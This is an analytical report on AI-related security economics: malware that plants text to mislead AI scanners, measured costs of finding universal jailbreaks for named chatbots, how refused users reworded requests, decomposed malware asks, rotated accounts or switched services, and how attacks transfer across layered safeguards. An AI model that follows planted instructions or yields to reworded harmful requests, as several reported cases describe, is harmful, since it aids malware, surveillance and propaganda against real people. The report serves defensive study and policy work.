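A larger collection suggests that much AI-linked malware never reaches a victim. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some link to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* reports that only 12 of them, or 3%, had reached computers in ordinary use. At the same rate, two or three of Talos's 84 samples would have done so.

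That estimate could easily be wrong. The 405 samples included ransomware partly written by AI and installers that borrowed the name of a popular AI app, so they aren't a close match for Talos's collection. Unit 42 also checked the samples against its company's records, which would miss attacks on organizations that don't use the company's products. A script prepared for one target in Ukraine, for example, might never appear in those records.

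Imitation is another possible cause of the increase. Check Point's June 2025 report presumably gave other malware writers the idea, regardless of how widely they thought AI scanners were used. Publicity and adoption grew over the same period, so counting attempts isn't enough to separate their effects.

The kinds of files attackers choose might show whether adoption drives the attempts. If it does, planted text should be most common in the files that AI scanners read most often, even after allowing for how easily an author can add it. ESET says that attempts have appeared especially in malicious software packages. This would fit if package scanners adopted language models early, but packages also contain readable code, where comments are easy to insert and easy for researchers to find. A count of planted text in each kind of file, before and after AI scanners for that kind became common,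 would be much better evidence.

The evidence for early experimentation at low adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence for widespread adaptation. The groups behind Gaslight and the Ukrainian attack are important exceptions because they put the text into working malware. Neither case shows whether the text deceived a scanner.

### Using the text as evidence

Planted text can also expose malware. The text must be in plain form for a language model to read it, so ordinary software can search for it too. Cadieux advises security teams to flag any program that contains commands addressed to analysis systems.

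Adding the text therefore has some downside for the attacker. Suppose an attacker sends a file to 1,000 organizations. An AI scanner would catch it at 100 of them, and the other 900 would miss it. Text that works 35% of the time gets the file past 35 of the 100. But if 36 of the other 900 search for such text and catch the file because of it, the file gets past fewer organizations than it would have without the text.

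| Organizations with an AI scanner | Share of the others that must search for the text before it backfires |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 55% | 43% |

A simple search rule can thus create an adaptation threshold even when the bypass takes no effort. If 4% of the organizations without an AI scanner use the rule, adding the text benefits malware authors on balance only once about 10% of all organizations have an AI scanner. The threshold rises if organizations with AI scanners use the rule too. This may be one reason so few malware authors add such text, although there is no direct evidence that they reason this way.

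The rule will raise false alarms, because many legitimate software projects now include instructions for AI coding assistants. It must also recognize new wording. It works best alongside conventional scanning, as a reason to look more closely at a file.

Fetterman mainly recommends continuing to use AI analysis but building it to treat text from a file as evidence, never as an instruction. SentinelLABS gives similar advice and adds that developers should be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. This protects the model but can remove useful information, since the text inside a program often helps identify the program.

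Refusals need separate treatment because a model can refuse to analyze a file without misjudging it. ESET recommends that a scanner's failure to produce a result also trigger further checks. If a team follows this advice, text meant to hide malware by provoking a refusal will instead lead to closer inspection.

But those checks take time. If a scanner reads 100,000 files a day and refuses one in a thousand, the team has 100 extra files to examine every day. ESET warns that attackers could push AI systems towards steps that need human review to cause delays. A second automated scanner that doesn't use a language model could handle most of these files and leave only the doubtful ones for people.

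Teams could also use a model that refuses less often. In another Talos newsletter, *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco (2026) argues that defenders should be able to customize their models' guardrails. Hugging Face found in July 2026 that refusals can hinder defenders in other ways too. A model that refuses less would still need protection against text written to elicit a clean verdict.

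## What it costs to bypass or avoid a chatbot's safeguards

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can reword it, look for a jailbreak (a way to bypass the chatbot's safeguards) or try a different chatbot. Switching helps only if the other chatbot is easier to misuse, and in July 2026 the leading services differed greatly on this. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tried the same attacks on four companies' flagship models. Finding a reliable jailbreak cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

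### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as one way of writing the prompt that gets a model to comply with more than 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. There were 72 requests in each of five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

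The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced tester put together another 500. Trying all 1,500 on every request would have cost too much, so a jailbreak first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a subject, and then on at least half of 24. Only jailbreaks that passed both rounds were tried on all 72 requests.

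For the random search, the cost is what the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

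The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed, which sets a minimum cost for the search. The bound is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is harder to break.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 for Grok may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens each candidate cheaply, tests the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. The cost was $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the cheap screening, it rose to as much as $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

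All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices. Someone who had to build the software would pay much more, while someone who copied a working jailbreak from a forum would pay almost nothing.

The large differences between the four models do not extend to biology, for which the cost estimates include no universal jailbreak on any of them. The $58 for Grok is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, so the announcement is wrong to suggest that it bought an attack that worked in every subject.

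The automated scorer may have missed some biology jailbreaks, however. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that it had missed a third of the successful ones in biology, so a jailbreak that worked on every biology request might have scored only 67%, below the cutoff. Biology jailbreaks could still reach the cutoff, since the expert's set included ten universal ones for the older Grok 4.3.

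The scorer also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so a jailbroken model might give detailed instructions that don't work. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that such errors offer less protection as models become more capable.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may also have jailbreaks that this search could not find, because the researchers left out more expensive attacks that adjust to the target's replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. But safeguards that can be broken may still take a lot of work to break. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers broke every system they tried, but the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.

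Later rankings partly match FAR.AI's. In August 2026, F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last among that month's new models. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded in November how often a single attempt got a model to help with chemical weapons: 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. This fourfold difference is much smaller than the differences in July, but the two measures aren't comparable because a single success is far easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

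### When a weaker service is good enough

Someone who can get an answer from Grok for $58 has reason to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak for Fable 5 only if Fable's help is worth about $14,000 more to them. Few people would value the difference that highly. As long as one capable service is cheap to misuse, strong safeguards elsewhere mainly move misuse to that service. FAR.AI makes the same argument in its announcement, but adds that each further attempt gives someone another chance to notice the attacker.

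Fixing the weakest service may not raise an attacker's costs much. If Grok became as hard to break as Fable 5, the cheapest of the four to break would be Gemini at $278, only $220 more than before. If Google fixed Gemini too, the attacker could still turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When FAR.AI tested one of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026, attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

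Strong services are more attractive targets than the $14,000 cost suggests, for two reasons. Attackers can share a universal jailbreak, so a thousand people who split the cost equally would pay $14 each. And someone with a single question doesn't need one that works on three quarters of all requests.

The switching model predicts that attackers will put more effort into the strong services as weak ones disappear or fall behind in capability. This is only a prediction for now, and the opposite could happen. F5 reports that open models are catching up with closed ones in capability while the gap in security stays about the same. If that continues, switching will become more attractive, and attackers may put less effort into the strong services.

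Distillation (training a new model on another model's answers) could also keep models with weak safeguards available. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Improvements to a well-guarded model could then carry over to unguarded copies.

The release of Grok 4.5 could test this prediction. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biology jailbreaks in the expert's set, ten of which had worked on Grok 4.3, but it was no harder to break in the other four subjects. If attackers switch services as predicted, other services should have seen more attempts to get help with biological weapons after Grok 4.5 came out, without a similar rise for explosives or cyberattacks.

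Those providers could look for this in their own records. They should count attempts rather than banned accounts, because bans also rise when detection improves. They should also check what happened to Grok 4.3, since nobody needed to leave Grok if the older version remained available. The effect might still be too small to see if few attackers knew the biology jailbreaks had existed.

Providers would also need to agree on what counts as a serious attempt. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. With a common scale, providers could see whether the most serious jailbreaks were shifting towards the best-defended models.

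### What refused users did next

AI companies' reports on misuse describe several cases in which people who were refused stayed with the same chatbot and changed their request.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording whenever Claude objected. A user in China requested a report on suppressing unrest. The request failed, but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

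OpenAI has seen similar behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who asked for malware directly, failed to get it, and then asked for help with the code step by step. In all these cases, users adapted while staying on the same service, and rewording a request takes only minutes.

But a provider mostly sees the people who stay. Someone who leaves after one refusal looks much like a customer who lost interest, so these reports probably understate how often people switch. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* says that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

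Adversaries' use of several models is easier to document than switching after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding that the groups it banned used more than one model. One propaganda operation, probably based in Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. It may have needed those models simply to make videos, rather than to get around a refusal.

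A Kenyan case comes closer to being an example of someone switching chatbots. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspected repeat offenders on ChatGPT, and Anthropic's investigation then found someone using Claude to mass-produce political posts in Kenya. The operator may have moved to Claude after a ban from ChatGPT, or may have used both services all along.

The clearest example of switching comes from FAR.AI's own researchers. Commercial models often refused to rate the harmful requests for their test, so they used three open-weight models instead. They also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the requests. Their purpose was legitimate, but a criminal who met the same refusals could have switched models too.

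Users can also switch between models from the same company. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. The other people it caught had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable's stronger safeguards may have pushed them to those models, but Fable 5 was not yet publicly available when FAR.AI began testing at the end of June, so they had little time to misuse it. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

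Some adversaries want the best model and won't settle for a weaker one, even if it is easy to jailbreak. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

### How long a bypass lasts

The company that runs a chatbot can respond to a bypass faster than an antivirus vendor can. It can change the model or its filters on its own servers, and the fix applies everywhere at once, whereas an antivirus vendor must get an update onto each customer's computer. The chatbot company can also ban the account that used the bypass.

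People trying to bypass a chatbot's safeguards also find it harder to prepare in secret than Scan4You's customers did. Nobody can test a jailbreak on Claude without sending it to Anthropic, which can keep a record. Malware authors don't face this problem when they test against security products, and AI has made that testing faster since Scan4You. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

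Attackers pay more to keep access when the provider fixes jailbreaks quickly. If a jailbreak costs $58 to find and works for a month, an attacker pays $58 a month. If the provider fixes each jailbreak within a day and the next one costs the same to find, the attacker pays about $1,740 a month. At $14,000 per jailbreak, daily fixes would raise the monthly cost to $420,000.

Providers don't always respond that quickly. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor still worked on V4-Pro without changes. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

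Bans work less well when new accounts are easy to get. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic has also used bans to improve its detection, by studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

Other attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's paid account. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a single stolen key for about three weeks. A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the activity look like the real customer's. These attackers avoided a ban but still faced the model's refusals, so a complete bypass may need both a jailbreak and a supply of accounts.

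### Models that nobody can update

A company can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, even if it fixes the version on its own servers. A bypass for one of those copies can work for as long as someone keeps the file. Someone with a copy can also alter the model to remove its refusals. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes a growing body of research showing that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass. In December 2026, Whitehead reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents.

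Banning a user from a chatbot does not always disable the software they built with it. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran local AI models on its own computers, so no provider could switch it off, and it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

People might be more likely to modify popular open-weight models, because a modified copy would attract more users or customers. But the work is easy enough that even obscure models may eventually get a modified version, so popularity might affect how soon a model is modified more than whether it is.

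To test this, a researcher could record how often people downloaded each model before the first modified copy appeared, and how long that copy took to appear. The researcher would have to compare models of similar capability, because the best models attract both ordinary users and people who want to remove safeguards. Downloads of modified copies would measure demand, but not how many people used them to cause harm.

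### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for all frontier models, based on the attacks it tested. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets a model to help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties.

Timm and colleagues chose a minimum standard because it is much harder to define how secure a model should be. A model that fails the standard lacks protections other companies already use, but one that meets it may still be insecure, since attackers have methods that the standard leaves out. They also argue that if a cheap automated search can find a weakness, the developer can run the same search and fix the weakness first.

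They recommend several layers of defence, including guard classifiers and monitors that watch the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs that it is about to comply. According to the announcement, governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

The researchers say that developers can meet the standard by adopting publicly described defences, but that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of work. A company that starts now can learn from the others but may still need months of testing. If many companies copy the same defences, a bypass for one may also work on others.

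A public list of attacks could also tempt developers to block those attacks and little else. FAR.AI has kept some details private and plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should reduce this risk.

The standard would reduce displacement most if every capable service met it. If Gemini met it and Grok didn't, an attacker could still find a universal jailbreak for about $58. If all four models met it, attackers could still turn to open-weight models, whose developers can't force users to keep any filters. The standard would then protect mainly against misuse that open-weight models aren't good enough to help with.

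## Whether diverse safeguards hold up better than standard ones

When one bypass could defeat many companies' safeguards, the usual remedy is diversity, which Geer and colleagues recommended for operating systems in 2003. Diversity can mean that different deployments run different safeguards, so a bypass for one product leaves users of the others protected. It can also mean that a single deployment layers several safeguards, so an attack has to get past all of them.

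### How far one bypass reaches

Suppose a share a of targets run a safeguard, and k products divide those targets equally. A bypass for one product reaches a/k of all targets directly. It may also work on the other products, which protect a(1 − 1/k) of the targets. Let t be the transfer rate, the fraction of its effect that the bypass keeps on those products. Its total reach is then

a · [1/k + t(1 − 1/k)].

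With one product the bracket equals 1. The table gives its value for larger numbers of products, as a percentage of the monoculture case.

| Transfer rate | 2 products | 5 products | 20 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 24% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% |

The adaptation threshold is inversely proportional to the reach of a bypass. In the earlier example, a $900 bypass paid for itself once 10% of targets had the safeguard. With five products and no transfer between them, that threshold rises to 50%. With a transfer rate of 0.6, it rises only to about 15%. Adding more products then hardly helps, because the reach can't fall below the transfer rate.

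Equal shares are also the best case for defenders. An attacker will start with the most popular product. If that product covers a share s of the protected targets, the bracket becomes s + t(1 − s). When one product has 60% of the market and four have 10% each, a single bypass exposes 60% of protected targets even if it doesn't transfer to the other products.

Diverse safeguards delay bypasses but don't rule them out. If there are five equal products and a bypass for one doesn't work on the others, all five bypasses become worthwhile at the same adoption share, so an attacker who finds it profitable to bypass one product has reason to bypass them all.

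The points above apply to safeguards on the victim's side. On the provider's side, variety can help the adversary, who needs only one service that complies. Suppose each of five chatbots has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a particular jailbreak. If those chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one is vulnerable. If all five run the same safeguard, the chance is 10%.

### Measured transfer rates

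Measured rates at which attacks transfer between models range from almost nothing to more than half. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, attacked four open guard models that screen images and text. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) covers attacks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. The organizers then reran successful attacks on other models.

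| Source | Model that the attacks were made for | Success on that model | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Each of four guard models | 76–86% | 0.7–3.7% |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | Each of four Gemma generations | 12–34% | 1.4–7.9% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
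| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Qwen3 VL 235B | About the same | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Only Shi and colleagues tested guard models, and their attacks made the guards reject harmless pictures. Attacks that get harmful content past a guard might transfer at a higher or lower rate. If the figures from Shi and colleagues applied to those attacks too, the transfer rate t would be at most about 0.05, and using five products instead of one would cut the reach of a bypass to roughly a quarter.

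The competition's results are much less favorable to diversity. Attacks that beat the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, usually worked on weaker models too, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on robust ones. In a mixed market, someone who can break the best product may therefore be able to break most of the others, while a less skilled attacker is limited to the weak ones. However, the rerun included only 44 attacks on Opus, and the transfer rates may be inflated because contestants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports high transfer in an earlier competition and interprets it as a sign that different AI systems could fail together.

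Attacks on AI agents that handle payments transferred between models much less. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attempts to make an agent send money without permission, each against 14 models. In its main test levels, 83 attempts worked on at least one model, and none worked on more than five. On average, an attack that worked on one model also worked on about 5% of the others. Switching models would therefore probably stop a known attack, but the new model would have its own weaknesses.

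Another way to measure diversity is to count how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) did this with open models whose inner workings the attacker could see. Breaking all eight models in a group from five developers took an average of 5.4 attacks. Training all eight on answers from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the average to 4.1, and further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it to 3.8. For a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the same two steps lowered the average from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

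Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can make a group of models easier to break without making each one much weaker. In a group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced the models' average resistance to attack by about 5%, but reduced the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group by 15%. Distillation can thus reduce diversity even when the number of products on the market stays the same.

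Products can also share a weakness without anyone transferring a bypass between them. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors from two vendors and found that they missed 69%, 69% and 97% of one class of attack. Even if their misses overlapped as little as possible, 35% of those attacks would have got past all three. A general-purpose language model given the same task missed 81%.

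### When two layers fail together

For layers within one deployment, what matters is how often an attack gets past all of them. Suppose one layer lets through a fraction p₁ of attacks and another lets through p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the layers always fail on the same attacks. The fraction of attacks that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

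If two safeguard layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If their failures have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, both fail 6.4% of the time. The second layer then stops only about a third of what gets past the first, compared with nine tenths if the failures were independent.

Making each layer more reliable can help as much as making the layers more independent. Halving the correlation between the layers lowers the joint failure rate from 6.4% to 3.7%, while halving each layer's own failure rate instead lowers it to 3.1%.

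Independence between safeguards matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the layers are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the layers add nothing.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested engineers' hope that separate teams would make independent mistakes, using 27 programs written independently from the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard cases.

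Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained this mathematically by showing the effect of some inputs being hard for everyone. Suppose any layer misses one attack in ten 90% of the time because it is hard to detect, and misses the rest only about 1% of the time. Each layer then fails on about 10% of attacks overall, but two layers fail together on about 8%, even though neither influences the other and nobody copied anything.

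Two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures. However, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that if developers deliberately use different methods, their programs can in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently. Greylisting and nolisting achieved this against the botnets of 2014, since each stopped the malware that got past the other.

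### Seven safeguards on one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether safeguards for chatbots fail together. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023:

- a guard model that classifies both prompts and replies
- a filter for text that the chatbot itself finds improbable
- a simple statistical check for odd-looking text
- two probes, small classifiers that look for signs of harm in the chatbot's internal activity, one at an early stage of processing and one in the middle
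- a standing instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse harmful requests
- a voting system that makes several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the replies

The researchers used 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that searched for a wording that worked. The attack had information about which safeguard was in use and adjusted to it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier work confused three questions. The first is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard. The second is whether a single prompt gets past both, which the joint failure formula describes. The third is how much gets through when an attacker works against the whole stack at once, which is what matters to the company that runs it.

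When the researchers used a new prompt for each safeguard, the correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the chatbot with no safeguards correlated at 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, which is less than the baseline varied from run to run. So the experiment gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond the chatbot's tendency to give in to some requests more easily than others. The difficulty of the requests accounted for about 71% of the correlation.

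This doesn't mean that the safeguards were independent. Overlap between two layers makes the second less useful to a deployer, whether the overlap comes from the safeguards or from the requests.

When the researchers gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786. Four of the other six blocked few or none and almost always left the chatbot's reply unchanged. The correlation between two of those four was exactly 1 because neither did anything.

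The full stack let through 2% of the attacks, about the same as the 3% that got past the guard model alone. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57%, more than the 47% expected from their separate results. For example, the voting system alone let through 65%, and the odd-text check alone let through 74%. If the two were independent, 48% of attacks would get past both, but 66% did, which is no better than the voting system by itself.

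Layered safeguards also refused more harmless requests than separate tests of each one would predict. The chatbot alone refused 8% of a set of harmless requests, and with the guard model it refused 26%. The refusals of all seven safeguards, measured one at a time, add up to 60%. The full stack refused 83%, because it also refused requests that no single safeguard would have refused.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. This attack generally succeeded less often because it had about a thirtieth of the earlier attack's search budget. The table compares the two attacks for some of the safeguards.

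| Safeguard | Success of the first attack | Success of the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Voting system | 65% | 19% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |

After the first attack, the guard model looked like the only safeguard worth keeping, but it was little better than no safeguard against the second. The instruction to refuse was useless against the first attack but cut the success of the second by two thirds. A company that tested only the first attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the instruction that worked better against the second. These results support layering safeguards more strongly than the correlations do. The comparison with no safeguard probably understates how much the safeguards helped, because the attacker got extra search time against protected models.

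The models tested were small and old, which limits how far these results generalize. When the researchers repeated the work on Llama-2-7b, another 2023 model that refuses more readily, the first attack succeeded only 15% of the time without safeguards. With so few successes, the baseline varied between 0.17 and 0.50, and comparing pairs became meaningless. Today's leading chatbots are even harder to break, so the same method might produce no successes to correlate. The guard model was also slightly larger than the chatbots it protected, whereas a provider that screens every request would normally want a much smaller one.

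The stack also did worse than expected on Llama-2. Without the guard model, it let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% expected from testing the safeguards separately. The error was in the same direction on both models, which is a good reason to attack a stack as a whole before relying on it.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Providers increasingly use one AI model to check another, and may hope that a model from a different company will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8% in same-family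 pairs. With a different method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the share was higher for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

The gain was so small because correlation accounts for only part of the joint failures in the formula, and the models' own error rates account for the rest. Across pairs, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate checker matters much more than choosing one from another company.

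Choosing the models more carefully works better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Models with less in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. However, the questions came from ordinary benchmarks, and nobody was trying to fool the models.

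Mixing models looks more promising for reducing false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared the mistakes of five models that searched computer records for signs of an intrusion. Most false alarms came from only one or two models, so requiring three models to agree would remove most of them. However, this could also discard real attacks that only one model detected. The study did not compare missed attacks in the same way, because a model that misses an attack leaves little to compare.

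The same concern applies to alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai examined seven of these, including training on human feedback, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal activity. For each, they asked which of seven general conditions might make it fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to sacrifice performance for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable differences. Their analysis was theoretical, so it gives no values for ρ.

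Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways. The formula supports their argument. If the first layer fails 10% of the time, and a second layer also fails 10% of the time with failures correlated at 0.6 with the first's, both fail together 6.4% of the time. With a second layer that fails 30% of the time but independently of the first, both fail together only 3% of the time.

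### Concentration in AI safety tools

Nobody seems to have published market shares for guard models or other AI safety tools. The nearest evidence is about AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. Refusal training is built into a model, so its market is as concentrated as the market for models. The market for separate guard models could be more or less concentrated.

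Counting brands would probably overstate how varied safeguards are. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares fifteen prompt injection detectors, several of which are built on the same language model, DeBERTa. A useful survey would therefore record each tool's base model and number of deployments. The most important figure for the reach formula is the largest share that any one tool or base model holds among the targets attackers care about.

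### The case for a standard safeguard

A standard product can make up for its lack of variety with faster repairs. An attacker's earnings from a bypass depend on its reach multiplied by its lifetime. With five products and a transfer rate of 0.6, variety cuts the reach to 68%. If the makers of the varied products take 30 days to fix a bypass, a standard product is the less rewarding target as long as its maker takes less than about 20 days. With a transfer rate of 0.05, its maker would have to fix a bypass within about a week. The choice therefore depends on the transfer rate and the time to a fix, both of which vendors could measure. Rushing a fix to every customer risks a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage.

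The maker of a popular product also sees more attacks, and sooner. But companies can share information about attacks without using the same safeguard. The organizers of the competition on AI agents gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and shared the complete data with government institutes in Britain and the United States.

One product would also be easier to audit than fifty, but a good audit is hard to design. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on public tests, at 91%, but scored only 34% on new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts. An auditor who relied on the public tests would have made Qwen3Guard-8B the standard.

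A standard could also spare organizations from relying on weak home-made tools. Suppose the standard blocks 90% of attacks and the home-made tools block 50%. Even if attackers have a bypass that restores half of the blocked attacks, the standard lets through 55%, compared with 50% for the home-made tools when nobody is trying to evade them. Weak tools have a high adaptation threshold only because attackers already get most of what they want. The number of successful attacks is therefore a better policy target than the adaptation threshold alone.

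### The case for variety

Diverse safeguards limit how much one bypass can do and shrink the market for each bypass. Both benefits depend on a bypass for one safeguard rarely working on others. The benefits are real if the figures for guard models and payment agents are typical, but modest if the figures from the competition are typical.

Diversity also hedges against choosing a bad standard. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that a detector's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. With each detector set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, Prismor caught 72% of attacks on one benchmark for AI agents and 15% on another, while Sheltron caught 20% on the first and 95% on the second. If everyone had standardized on Prismor because of the 72%, organizations whose work resembled the second benchmark would have had very little protection. However, two detectors, Horizon-Labs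 and Wolf Defender, did best on both, so broader testing might still identify a good standard.

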